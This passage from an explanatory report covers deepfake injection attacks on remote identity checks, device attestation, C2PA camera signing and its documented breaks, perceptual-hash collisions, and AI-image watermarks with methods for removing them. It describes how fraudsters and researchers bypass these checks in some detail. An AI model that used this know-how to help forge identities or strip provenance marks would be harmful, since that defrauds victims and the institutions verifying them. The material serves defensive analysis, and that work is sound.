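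Compression and cleaning sometimes remove such changes. Blurring the stored pictures defeated cloaks that Cherepanova and colleagues had computed without blur, but not those computed with it. JPEG compression weakened Fawkes, but it reduced the recogniser's accuracy on other people even more. *AEGIS*, which protects animated 3D heads from face matchers, tested 49 kinds of processing. With its less visible version, an unfamiliar matcher set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 recognised the person in 4.8% of cases on average, 11.7% after a network had restored the face and 15% after the strongest cleaning.

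Those results are encouraging for protection against recognition, but they are weaker evidence of protection against swapping and cloning. *AEGIS* hides the identity of a head but does not stop anyone from making one. A forger also has an advantage over a company that runs bulk searches, because the forger can see or hear at once whether a fake has failed. The forger can then clean the file another way, try another program or look for another recording.

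Protective sounds also have to still work after MP3 compression or a telephone call, so they usually have to be louder. Current cloning programs need so little speech that one unprotected clip is enough to clone a voice.

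## Forged video fed directly into identity checks, from 2021

One unprotected photograph can be enough to forge the video for an online identity check. Banks, airlines and government offices use these checks to enrol people remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document with a phone or laptop, then takes a selfie or records a short video. An app sends both to a server, where software examines the document, checks that the applicant is a living person and compares the face with the document's photograph. Some services also run a deepfake detector before comparing the faces.

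In an injection attack, the attacker doesn't show the camera a printed photograph or a screen, but replaces the video somewhere between the lens and the server, and the camera may record nothing.

### What the server receives

A phone's camera passes its data to the operating system, which passes it to the app, which sends it to the server. If an attacker holds up a screen playing a forged video, the video is altered by being displayed and then filmed before it reaches the server. Injecting the video after the camera stage avoids both alterations.

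An injected video doesn't have the usual signs of a screen, such as moiré, glare and visible edges, because those come from D and C. If the attacker made v by swapping the victim's face onto a recording of their own, most of the picture is genuine, showing a living person in a real room with the noise of a real camera. The server has to find traces of the swap. A stolen recording of the victim wouldn't contain those traces, so the server could reject it only because it came by the wrong route or because the person in it didn't respond to a prompt.

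Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider presentation attacks mostly manual and small in scale, while someone who has found a way to inject data can do it again in volume. If a check stopped 95% of attempts, a thief with 1,000 stolen identities could expect to open 50 accounts by trying each identity once. A limit on failed attempts per customer wouldn't help, because no customer would have more than one.

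### A tax fraud in Shanghai

Criminals were using this method before researchers measured it. In January 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai announced a case against two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal details and high-definition photographs from an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths.

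An unnamed suspect said the group used a special phone whose camera didn't start during the check, so that the tax authority's system received the prepared video. The group's shell company could then issue false tax invoices. Their total face value was 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), which is not the amount stolen. The case shows that the attack worked on a government system, but nobody has published how many attempts failed.

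We also don't know how common such attacks are today. A market report by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecasts more than 4 billion of them by 2028. Vendors report steep growth, but each counts only the attempts it detected, which leaves out attacks that succeeded unnoticed. A vendor's count can also rise because it gained customers, improved its detector or blocked the same attacker thousands of times.

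### Commercial services against deepfakes

In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021), Tariq, Jeon and Woo sent about 16,000 deepfake images to the celebrity recognition services of Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The most successful collection consisted of talking heads, which keep the celebrity's own face and change its movements. Microsoft's service named the intended celebrity in 78% of these images and Amazon's in 68.7%. A collection of face swaps succeeded less than 22% of the time with both services.

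The study's highest attack success rate, 99.9%, includes every case in which the service named any celebrity, even the wrong one. Naver's service repeatedly named the wrong people, which raised the success rate but wouldn't help an attacker impersonate a chosen person. Tariq and colleagues also tested only recognition, where a good deepfake should match its subject, so their results don't show that a deepfake would pass a complete identity check.

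Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, tested the liveness services that companies build into their apps. They hid the vendors' names. They assumed that the attacker had one photograph of the victim and no knowledge of how the software worked. These are some of the highest shares of forgeries that passed every check, including the face match, on services from six Chinese vendors:

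| What the applicant submits | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| A single picture | Over 95% on two of five services |
| A silent video | Over 40% on all five services, over 90% on one |
| A video with spoken random digits | Over 60% on one of four services |
| A video with prompted movements | Up to 80% on one of two services |

Services from outside China did no better. A German vendor's service accepted 84% of forgeries when it used a silent video and 82% when it prompted for movements. A French service that examined single pictures accepted 90%, and a Korean one 52%.

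Random digits added little security because most of the services checked the face and the sound separately. A synthetic voice reading the right digits was enough, even if the lips didn't match, and longer strings of digits made no difference. One service compared the lips with the sound and rejected every mismatched forgery, but was vulnerable when the forged lips moved correctly. None of the six Chinese vendors' services checked whether consecutive frames followed naturally.

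Two of the six vendors ran a deepfake detector. One detector accepted about 60% of the silent videos from one forgery program but only 37% of genuine videos. On two services, forged pictures also passed more often than genuine ones, by 78% to 68% and by 56% to 42%. The picture comparison is weaker evidence against the services than it seems, because Li and colleagues put the victims' faces into pictures that the service had already accepted, while the genuine pictures were a sample from social media with varied lighting and poses.

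The results also depended on how much the attacker prepared. On one service, a forgery program's success rate rose from 22% to 92% after Li and colleagues adapted the victim's photograph to the service's picture check and improved the program's training. On another service, the same changes raised the rate only from 5% to 20%.

In most of these tests, the researchers uploaded files straight to the vendor's server, which bypassed any protection in a customer's app. They therefore also tested four apps in public use, from an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government, by replacing the camera's video on a phone and using accounts lent by volunteers. The attack succeeded on all four, though the study records only success or failure for each. It also worked on three of four demonstration apps. The fourth checked for continuity between frames, and the closest forgery narrowly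 failed to meet its threshold.

The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced a project to detect deepfakes. Attackers and vendors have had four years to improve since then, so the rates are poor estimates of what would happen now. But the rates show that vendors had sold liveness checks without preparing for this attack.

### Proof from the phone

The most direct defence is to verify that the video came from a real camera. In device attestation, the server sends the phone a random number c, and a protected chip in the phone returns

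Sign_k(c, m)

Here k is a secret key inside the chip, and m is a summary of the software that the phone has started. The server verifies the signature with the matching public key, then checks that m belongs to an unaltered phone and app. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

Attestation works only if nobody can extract k and if m covers every program that can change the video. A flaw in approved software can break the second condition, because an attacker who exploits it may be able to alter the video without changing m.

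Signed capture goes further by attaching a signature to the recording itself:

Sign_k(c, H(v))

H(v) is a short fingerprint of the video that changes if anyone alters a frame. The signature protects the video only if the camera signs it before an attacker can reach it, because the camera would sign a forgery that entered first. An unaltered phone can also film a screen and sign the result, so the server still needs a liveness check to tell whether a real person was in front of the lens.

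Many cameras can't provide such proof, which is the main obstacle. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation inside the camera technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras have no protection. A bank that requires attestation turns away honest customers with laptops or old phones. If the bank exempts them, attackers can claim to have an old phone too.

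### Prompts, video analysis and patterns of use

Unpredictable prompts work only if a forger can't produce the right response in time. If an app asks for three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, a prepared video has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. But an attacker with a live face-swapping program can perform the movements as the app requests them. The German service's results, 84% without prompts and 82% with them, suggest that random prompts may do little to stop such an attack.

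Flashes of coloured light are harder to imitate, because the reflection has to fit the shape of the face and arrive on time. But face-swapping programs try to preserve the lighting of the original recording, so an attacker who sits in front of the flashing screen might transfer the right reflections to the victim's face. A strict deadline would make this harder, since a program that handles 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each, but customers with slow phones or connections would also fail the check.

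When an employee conducts the check by video call, the prompts can be more varied. NIST requires providers to include random requests, such as asking the person to move an object between the camera and their face. A face-swapping program then has to work out which parts of the face the object hides in every frame. Providers must also train employees to notice long delays, sound that doesn't match the lips, and uneven skin tone or resolution.

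Software that analyses the video relies on the forgery having left traces similar to those in its training data. An identity check has an advantage over a newsroom because it receives the video before a social media platform has shrunk and compressed it. Unfamiliar forgeries remain a problem, however. According to NIST's *GenAI* page, the performance of current detectors falls by 45% to 50% when they are used in different conditions.

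Network and behaviour checks look for signs of fraud other than the face, such as a phone that has applied under 40 names, a network address on a blocklist, or a phone number recently moved to another device. They depend on attackers repeating themselves or reusing suspicious equipment, which is a reasonable assumption for bulk fraud. The checks therefore help against attackers who exploit how easily an injection can be repeated, but they are much less useful against a thief who makes one careful attempt on a valuable account from a phone with no suspicious history.

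### When the attacker owns the phone

Remote identity checks run on equipment the applicant supplies, so a fraudulent applicant can alter the phone's operating system before installing the app.

An app can check for virtual cameras, for software that imitates a phone, and for signs of an altered system. But it has to get most of this information from the operating system, and an altered system can return false answers. Liveness software and prompt timers that run on the phone have the same weakness. Encryption between the phone and the server doesn't help either, because it protects whatever video the app sends, including a forged one.

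Adding more checks of this kind may achieve very little if a single alteration to the phone can disable them all. Suppose an app has three checks, and each stops 90% of attacks. If their failures were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would pass all three, but an attack that includes such an alteration always passes.

Attestation from a protected chip is designed to reveal the altered software, and should do so unless the attacker has extracted a key or found a flaw that leaves the chip's summary of the software unchanged. Server-side analysis and network records also still work. NIST requires providers to notify applicants at a verified address or phone number that they have passed an identity check, with instructions for disputing it, so the notice can reach the victim without going through the attacker's phone. It can't stop the account from being opened, but the victim may be able to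 close it before much harm is done.

### Tests for injection

Laboratories that test liveness detection don't insert data behind the camera, so a pass doesn't show how often an injected video would get through. The vendor of the German service had passed tests at two levels under the liveness standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, but the service accepted more than four fifths of the deepfakes.

Liveness checks can still help somewhat against injection, because they force the attacker to make a forgery that looks and moves like a living person. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists a combination of active and passive liveness checks among its countermeasures, along with sensor authentication and analysis of the incoming files. Measuring how much liveness checks help against injection requires a separate test.

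The European specification CEN/TS 18099 describes how to do so. It separates the forged content, which it calls the injection attack instrument, from the method of inserting it. The chance that an attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(insertion works) × P(forgery passes, given that it was inserted)

If a product blocks 90% of insertions and detects 80% of the forgeries that get through, 2% of attacks succeed. If attackers then find an insertion method that always works, the success rate rises to 20%. A customer can anticipate this only by knowing both figures, not just the combined 2%.

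SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish standards institute's page for the standard, lists February 2026 as the current edition's approval date. The standard's tests must include genuine users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. They leave out presentation attacks, so a buyer needs a separate test for those. Because they also leave out the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, a pass doesn't establish that the keys behind a product's attestation are safe.

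The laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. Each attack receives a weight for the time, skill and access it requires. Level 2 includes virtual cameras, and Level 3 adds attacks from a phone with an altered operating system.

These weights can fall as better tools make an attack easier. An attack too difficult for Level 3 when a product passed may belong in Level 3 a year later, so an old result may not cover every attack now in that level. iBeta also counts an attack as stopped if any part of the system stops it. That is sensible for a complete product, but a bank that buys only the video analysis can't rely on a result that depended on the vendor's app.

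An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* page listed it as a working draft in mid-2026, with almost the same scope as the European document. Experts are discussing a list of insertion methods that every test would have to include. The European identity-proofing standard ETSI EN 119 461 already requires injection testing and documented evidence.

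### Rules and government tests in the United States

NIST's July 2025 guidelines on identity proofing have a section on injection and forged media. Other sections cover fraud and network security. The main measures are:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Check for signs of a virtual camera, phone emulator or altered phone | Required |
| Analyse all submitted pictures and video for forgery | Required |
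| Send data only over authenticated, protected channels | Required |
| Check the connection for warning signs such as blocklisted addresses | Required |
| Authenticate the sensor or use device attestation | Recommended |
| Look for traces of known AI generators | Recommended |
| Look for devices or patterns that recur across applications | Recommended |

Attestation, the strongest protection against an attacker who controls the phone, is only recommended, but the rules for matching and liveness are firmer. The login limit of one false match in 10,000 also applies to identity checks, and a provider's face matcher may reject at most 1 in 100 genuine applicants. The 7% limit on successful presentation attacks, only recommended at login, is compulsory for identity checks.

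There is no such limit for injected deepfakes. Providers have to test their forgery detectors on available fakes, record the share they miss, and give that figure to client agencies that ask for it. A provider whose detector missed half the fakes could still comply. This may be realistic while tests are immature, but it leaves each agency to decide how many misses are too many.

NIST permits document-checking software to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine cards. In the document track of the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, five of seven systems accepted more forged cards than the organisers' minimum standard allowed, and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update. One system rejected over 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of forgeries.

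The Department of Homeland Security is extending the rally to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes, Kimery (2026) reported in September in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. The next round also has harder test data, and the department plans to name the vendors in the results of the round after that, according to Singal (2026) in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. Named results would let buyers compare products without relying on the figures each vendor chooses to publish.

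Government services can also stop relying on photographs of cards. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences in September 2026. *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider move to cryptographic and device-based defences. The issuing state signs the data in such a licence, so the server can verify the signature instead of checking whether a picture shows a real card. A forger can't produce that signature with an image generator, but a thief who has the victim's unlocked phone may be able to use the genuine licence.

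## Cameras that sign their recordings, from 2021

A camera can sign a photograph much as a state signs a mobile driver's licence, so that anyone can check whether the file has changed since signing. Canon introduced an early system of this kind in 2002. Its cameras added a short authentication code to each picture, and a separate kit, which later cost about $700, checked whether the picture was original. In September 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft warned Canon that it could forge the codes.

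Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, explained why Canon's authentication codes could be forged. Canon computed each code from the file and a secret key. The same key made and checked the code, so every camera had to contain a key, and Sklyarov extracted it. On older models, one key was enough to forge pictures from any camera of that model. Newer cameras each had their own key, but a forger could use one of those keys to imitate any other camera.

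Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) reports that ElcomSoft demonstrated the flaw with correctly signed pictures of the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle and of astronauts planting a Soviet flag on the moon. In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had also extracted Nikon's signing key (ElcomSoft, 2011). Its forged pictures passed the check in Nikon's software, and ElcomSoft listed nine affected camera models.

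Sklyarov saw no way for Canon to repair cameras it had already sold. For future models, he recommended keeping the key in a chip from which it can't be read, and preventing the camera from running outside code that could use the chip to sign a forgery. Protected chips are now common, and recent attackers have made cameras and phones sign forgeries instead of stealing their keys.

### How a signed record works

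The main format today comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. A camera or program that follows the standard first computes a hash of the file x:

h = H(x)

As in signed capture for identity checks, the hash is a short fingerprint of the file, typically 256 bits long. If the hash function is secure, nobody can find two files with the same hash.

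The device then lists its statements about the file, such as the time of capture or the edits made. C2PA calls these statements assertions. The device combines them with h and signs the result with its private key k:

σ = Sign_k(h, assertions)

The signature and the assertions form a record called a manifest, which is usually stored in the file. Cropping the picture changes its hash, so the editing program writes a new manifest that refers to the old one, then signs the new one with its own key.

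To check a picture, a validator recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the public key that matches k. The validator needs no secret, unlike Canon's kit. It must also establish whose key it is, so the record includes a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular product or company. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, as websites do. The validator traces the certificate to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on a trust list. C2PA's official lists have replaced an interim one, which the Content Authenticity Initiative froze on 1 January 2026.

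A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the key signed the record, and that nobody has since changed the part of the file that the hash covers. It doesn't prove that the scene was real or that the assertions are true. The hash has to skip part of the file, because the record is stored in the file and can't contain a hash of itself. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 and found that forgers could use the skipped range to make undetectable changes.

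### Who signs, and who checks the signers

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications that use the standard. Version 2.3 was released in January 2026, and version 2.4 was out by August. Google's Pixel 10 phones add a signed record to every photograph taken with their camera app. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers. As of December 2026, however, the service covers only still pictures.

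C2PA launched a conformance programme in June 2025 for devices, software and the authorities that issue certificates, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The programme began with two levels of assurance. In the first phase, companies declared that their own products met the requirements, according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025).

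C2PA says that the programme vets products against stringent requirements, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 certified products without a technical review or defined requirements. Their criticism concerns an early version, but being listed is still weak evidence that anyone has tried to attack a product.

### A Nikon camera that signed a flying pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture, but it accepted an existing file as one of the exposures and signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Horshack first used a picture from a camera without signing enabled. Within weeks, the camera had also signed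 an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued for it, which also removed the proof from honest photographers' pictures. If a thief steals a key on a known date, pictures with a trusted timestamp from before the theft can still be verified. Timestamps could not help here because Nikon's flaw had existed since the launch.

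Revocation also didn't stop the forgeries at once. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's service. C2PA's software could check for revoked certificates, but the available validation tools didn't do so by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The forged pictures failed the check when Horshack forced it to run.

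The problem went beyond Nikon. Golaszewski and colleagues found that conforming validators accepted records signed with certificates already known to be compromised, and that different validators gave different results. Google adopted some of their proposed improvements in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3.

### Signing closer to the sensor

Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel camera app has the highest rating in C2PA's programme. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) included an AI-generated picture with a valid record describing it as an unedited photograph from that app. YouTube also labelled a forged video as "captured with a camera" until Google apparently removed the label.

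Buchanan had taken control of the phone's operating system, which could ask the protected chip to sign any file without the signing key ever leaving the chip. As in the identity checks described earlier, attestation didn't reveal the change, because the exploit left the software that the chip reports on looking unaltered. Updates can fix some of the flaws that allow such attacks, but Buchanan argues that many phones also have hardware weaknesses that no update can fix.

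In September, Apple (2026) moved the signature to an earlier stage with Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The image sensor has its own key and signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them, so controlling the operating system isn't enough to insert a false picture. Reference Image doesn't use the C2PA format.

If the owner wants a viewable photograph, the phone sends the signed file to Apple's servers, which check that the sensor belongs to that phone, convert the raw pixels into a picture and sign the result. Apple says that not even its staff can see the image during this process, and that outside experts can inspect the conversion software.

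The system also limits when the picture could have been taken. A phone receives a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average, and the file includes the latest one. Nobody could have known that token before it was issued, so the picture must have been taken later. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time. If the phone is offline, it can get that token later, but the range of possible times becomes wider.

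### Photographing a screen

The sensor's signature would still be valid if the camera were pointed at a screen showing a forgery. Before Apple's system came out, Buchanan predicted that attackers would turn to this method because Apple controls both the hardware and the software. Developers raised the same objection after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

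Apple checks the raw data for fraud by scoring whether it has the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. But a photograph of a screen also comes from a genuine sensor, so detecting recaptured screens would require looking for other signs, such as moiré. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple doesn't say in its technical paper whether the analysis includes such a check.

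Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can record whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. One way to tell is to compare two slightly different views of the scene, as a stereo depth camera does. If the views are 4 mm apart and the focal length is 2,700 pixels, a person 2 metres away shifts 2.7 pixels more between the views than a wall 4 metres away, while every point on a screen facing the camera shifts equally. If everything in a landscape is more than 100 metres away, the shifts differ by at most about 0.1 pixels, so a real view can also look flat. The camera could still distinguish the landscape from a nearby screen by measuring how far away each is, but a large, distant screen would be harder to detect.

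Depth data is therefore most useful for close subjects. A forger might get past a depth check by adding false depth, as *DepthFake* did with projected dots, or by photographing a physical model. Depth data also cannot reveal that actors staged a scene or that a caption gives the wrong city.

### Lost records and how to find them again

Removing the signed record from a picture takes no skill. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many social media platforms discard such data when they resize and compress an upload. The picture then looks like one that was never signed.

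A company can keep a copy of the record in a database and find it through a watermark in the picture, as long as the watermark survives. Or it can search the database by perceptual hash, a short number that stays nearly the same when the picture is resized or compressed. A simple version shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the others, which gives 64 bits.

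The search has to tolerate a few differing bits, but a small increase in tolerance produces many more false matches. If the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, a search of 10 billion pictures that allowed up to five differing bits would produce a false match about once in 220 searches, while allowing up to ten would produce about 100 false matches in every search. Real pictures would produce false matches more often because many share features, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

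An attacker can also create collisions on purpose. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash, a perceptual hash computed by a neural network, to look for known child abuse images among photographs uploaded to iCloud. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the network from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. They could use the network's gradients to make these pictures, as with other adversarial examples. Apple replied that a second hash on its servers would catch such cases, but it later abandoned the plan.

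If a provenance service relied on such a hash, a forger could make a fake that retrieved a real photograph's record. The service should show the original picture next to the one being checked, not just a label saying "verified". Viewers would then see that the pictures differ, which would make the fake much less useful.

### Misleading records and missing ones

Attackers can also use a valid record to discredit a genuine photograph. An attacker could remove the record from a news photograph and run the picture through an AI editor that hardly changes it but signs the output as AI-edited. The new record is true, but viewers may take it to mean that the event never happened. The photographer can respond with an earlier signed copy if its date is reliable. Golaszewski and colleagues found that signing programs and validators could disagree about the trusted timestamp, which lets an attacker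 alter it.

People may also treat an unsigned picture as suspicious. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust in a picture. How much it should do so depends on how many genuine pictures carry a record. Suppose 1% of pictures are fake and none of the fakes has a valid signature:

| Genuine pictures that are signed | Share of unsigned pictures that are fake |
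|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 95% | 17% |

At 5% adoption, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. Even at 95%, five out of six unsigned pictures would be genuine, and many would probably come from people with old phones or reasons to hide their identity. Goedecke supports C2PA but expects it to take many years to cover all images, and to attract a lot of attention long before it becomes useful. His view seems right for unsigned pictures from strangers. A newspaper that receives a signed picture from its own photographer can benefit now, because the signature is useful whether or not other people sign their pictures.

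### Proving an edit without showing the original

If a newspaper crops a signed photograph or blurs a witness's face, the camera's signature no longer matches the image. The newspaper can sign the edited version itself, but readers then have to trust the newspaper and its software. Publishing the original would let readers check the edit, but would reveal the witness.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice. It is a short mathematical proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. For an edited picture y, the newspaper would prove:

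"I know a picture x and a camera signature σ such that σ is valid for H(x), and y = T(x)"

Here T is a permitted edit, such as a particular crop or blur. Readers can check the proof with the camera maker's public key without seeing x.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing. A 30-megapixel picture with three bytes per pixel takes up 90 million bytes uncompressed, and the common hash function SHA-256 processes it in about 1.4 million blocks of 64 bytes. Proving each block takes roughly 25,000 simple arithmetic constraints, so the hash alone needs about 35 billion. Researchers have therefore designed systems around hash functions that take less computing to prove, though a camera would have to use such a function when it signs. By 2024 these systems could handle pictures of about 30 megapixels, but producing a proof could take minutes or longer, far more time than checking it.

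That may be acceptable for a few important news photographs, but not yet for every picture on a phone. Apple's servers process pictures much faster, but users have to trust Apple's hardware and the experts who inspect its software. Neither method can detect when a permitted edit is misleading, such as a crop that removes a person whose presence would change the meaning of the scene.

### Photographers who must stay anonymous

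A signed record can omit the photographer's name, but if several pictures carry the same certificate or serial number, someone who identifies the photographer of one can identify who took the others. This could endanger a person documenting abuses by an army or the police. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own documentation lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech among the possible harms.

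Google describes its handling of certificates on Pixel phones as private by design. Apple puts the same signature on all its finished reference images, so an outsider shouldn't be able to tell whether two of them came from one phone. Gregory, who works at the human rights organisation WITNESS and has helped build camera apps for activists, praises Apple for separating trust in the image from the photographer's identity.

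The protection still depends on Apple. It keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph so that it can revoke pictures, according to a passage of Apple's paper quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026). The record doesn't include the images, but a government that obtained it could presumably link a photographer's pictures to each other. The risk is greater before Apple's servers have processed the picture. According to Apple's support page, quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, the unprocessed file may contain the phone's serial number and parts of the scene outside the zoomed view.

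Another reader worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone to make Apple revoke the phone's pictures. Apple can revoke one picture or everything from a sensor. Revoking only pictures taken after the attack would protect the earlier evidence, but Apple would need to know when the attack happened.

### If someone breaks the signatures

All these systems assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. Anyone who could would be able to sign forgeries in a camera maker's name without touching a camera. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

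The companies did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods, so the effect on signed photographs is unknown. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

C2PA's version 2.2 allows RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, neither of which is post-quantum. Apple's finished images already carry a composite signature that combines RSA-3072 with ML-DSA-87, a NIST post-quantum standard, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). If a validator requires both parts, a forger has to break both. But the sensor's signature needs to be equally strong, because anyone who could forge it might get Apple's servers to sign a false picture.

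New signature algorithms don't automatically protect old photographs. A forger who recovers a key from 2025 could sign a fake and date it to 2025, so that key's signatures on genuine pictures would prove little. An archive can protect its old pictures by getting a post-quantum timestamp on each one and its record while the original signature is still secure. The timestamp would show that the picture existed before anyone could forge the signature, as long as the hash function also remains secure.

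## Hidden marks in generated media, from 2023

A screenshot drops a picture's signed record but copies its pixels, so a signal hidden in the pixels can survive. Google announced a watermark of this kind, SynthID, in August 2023 and now adds it to all the pictures its AI tools make. Google says more than 180 billion items carry the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

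In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for the SynthID mark. The site recognises only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Support for Apple's models should follow soon, according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. A picture without the mark may still come from a generator that does not add it.

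### Three places to put a mark

SynthID marks a picture after the generator has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two networks, an encoder E that changes the pixels slightly and a decoder D that looks for the change. Engineers typically train such a pair together:

minimise over E and D: visible change + c · average over edits τ of [ error of D on τ(E(x, m)) ]

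Here x is the picture, m is the hidden message, and τ is a random edit such as cropping or compression. The constant c sets the weight given to reading the message reliably relative to image quality. The version that Google offers to partners hides 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. The method works with any generator because it needs only the finished picture.

Stable Signature, from Meta, builds the mark into the generator. It retrains the last part of the model, which turns internal numbers into pixels, so that every picture carries the same bits without a separate marking step.

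Tree-Ring puts the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. It draws rings in the noise's frequency pattern, and the noise then shapes the whole picture. The detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings. A newer scheme, PRC, uses a secret key to choose which noise values are positive and which negative. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from ordinary noise.

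### Counting the matching bits

Suppose a mark has 48 bits and the detector accepts a picture if at least 40 of them match. In an unmarked picture each bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance of a false alarm is

P = [ C(48, 40) + C(48, 41) + … + C(48, 48) ] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 1.65 in a million

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. A billion unmarked pictures would produce about 1,650 false alarms. If a company gave each of a million users a different code and compared every picture with all of them, an unmarked picture would match at least one code 81% of the time.

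The same sum gives the chance of finding a damaged mark, if errors in different bits are independent:

| Chance that each bit matches | Chance of at least 40 matches |
|---|---|
| 50% (no mark) | 0.00017% |
| 60% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 95% |

The second row also shows what happens if the coins aren't fair. If some feature of unmarked pictures, such as a plain sky, made each bit match 60% of the time, false alarms would be almost 280 times as common. Gowal and colleagues note that real decoders' bits usually don't behave like fair coins. They instead compare a picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

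p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

This needs no assumption about coins, but p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Supporting a false alarm rate of one in a million therefore takes about a million unmarked pictures, which must resemble the ones people will submit.

### Ways to remove a mark

In **regeneration**, the attacker redraws the picture with another model, either a diffusion model, as in the attack on deepfake detectors described earlier, or an autoencoder. The new picture loses fine detail, including many marks added to the pixels. Marks in the starting noise are harder to remove this way because they also affect the picture's broad structure, which the attacker wants to keep.

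**Frequency attacks** search for the changes that most disturb the picture's spectrum:

maximise over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, keeping the visible change small

UnMarker, by Kassis and Hengartner, is the best-known attack that splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns. The pair also designed the earlier attacks on voice checks. Changing pixels one by one disrupts marks in fine detail but may miss those in smooth, coarse patterns. According to *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), UnMarker therefore has a second stage, which uses adjustable filters to shift groups of neighbouring pixels together.

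**Learning from examples** works best when many pictures share one pattern. If the brightness at a given point in the image typically varies by 50 steps between pictures and the mark always adds 2, averaging 10,000 marked pictures shrinks the variation to 50/√10,000 = 0.5 steps. Subtracting the average of similar unmarked pictures then reveals the mark. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Reject and Report* that averaging reveals Tree-Ring's pattern, whereas PRC uses a new pattern for every picture.

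A single watermarked picture can be enough for an attacker to remove the watermark. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues at Meta trained a network to judge whether a picture looks watermarked, using artificial patterns instead of real watermarks. They then used the network's gradients to remove watermarks from pictures without knowing how the watermarks had been made.

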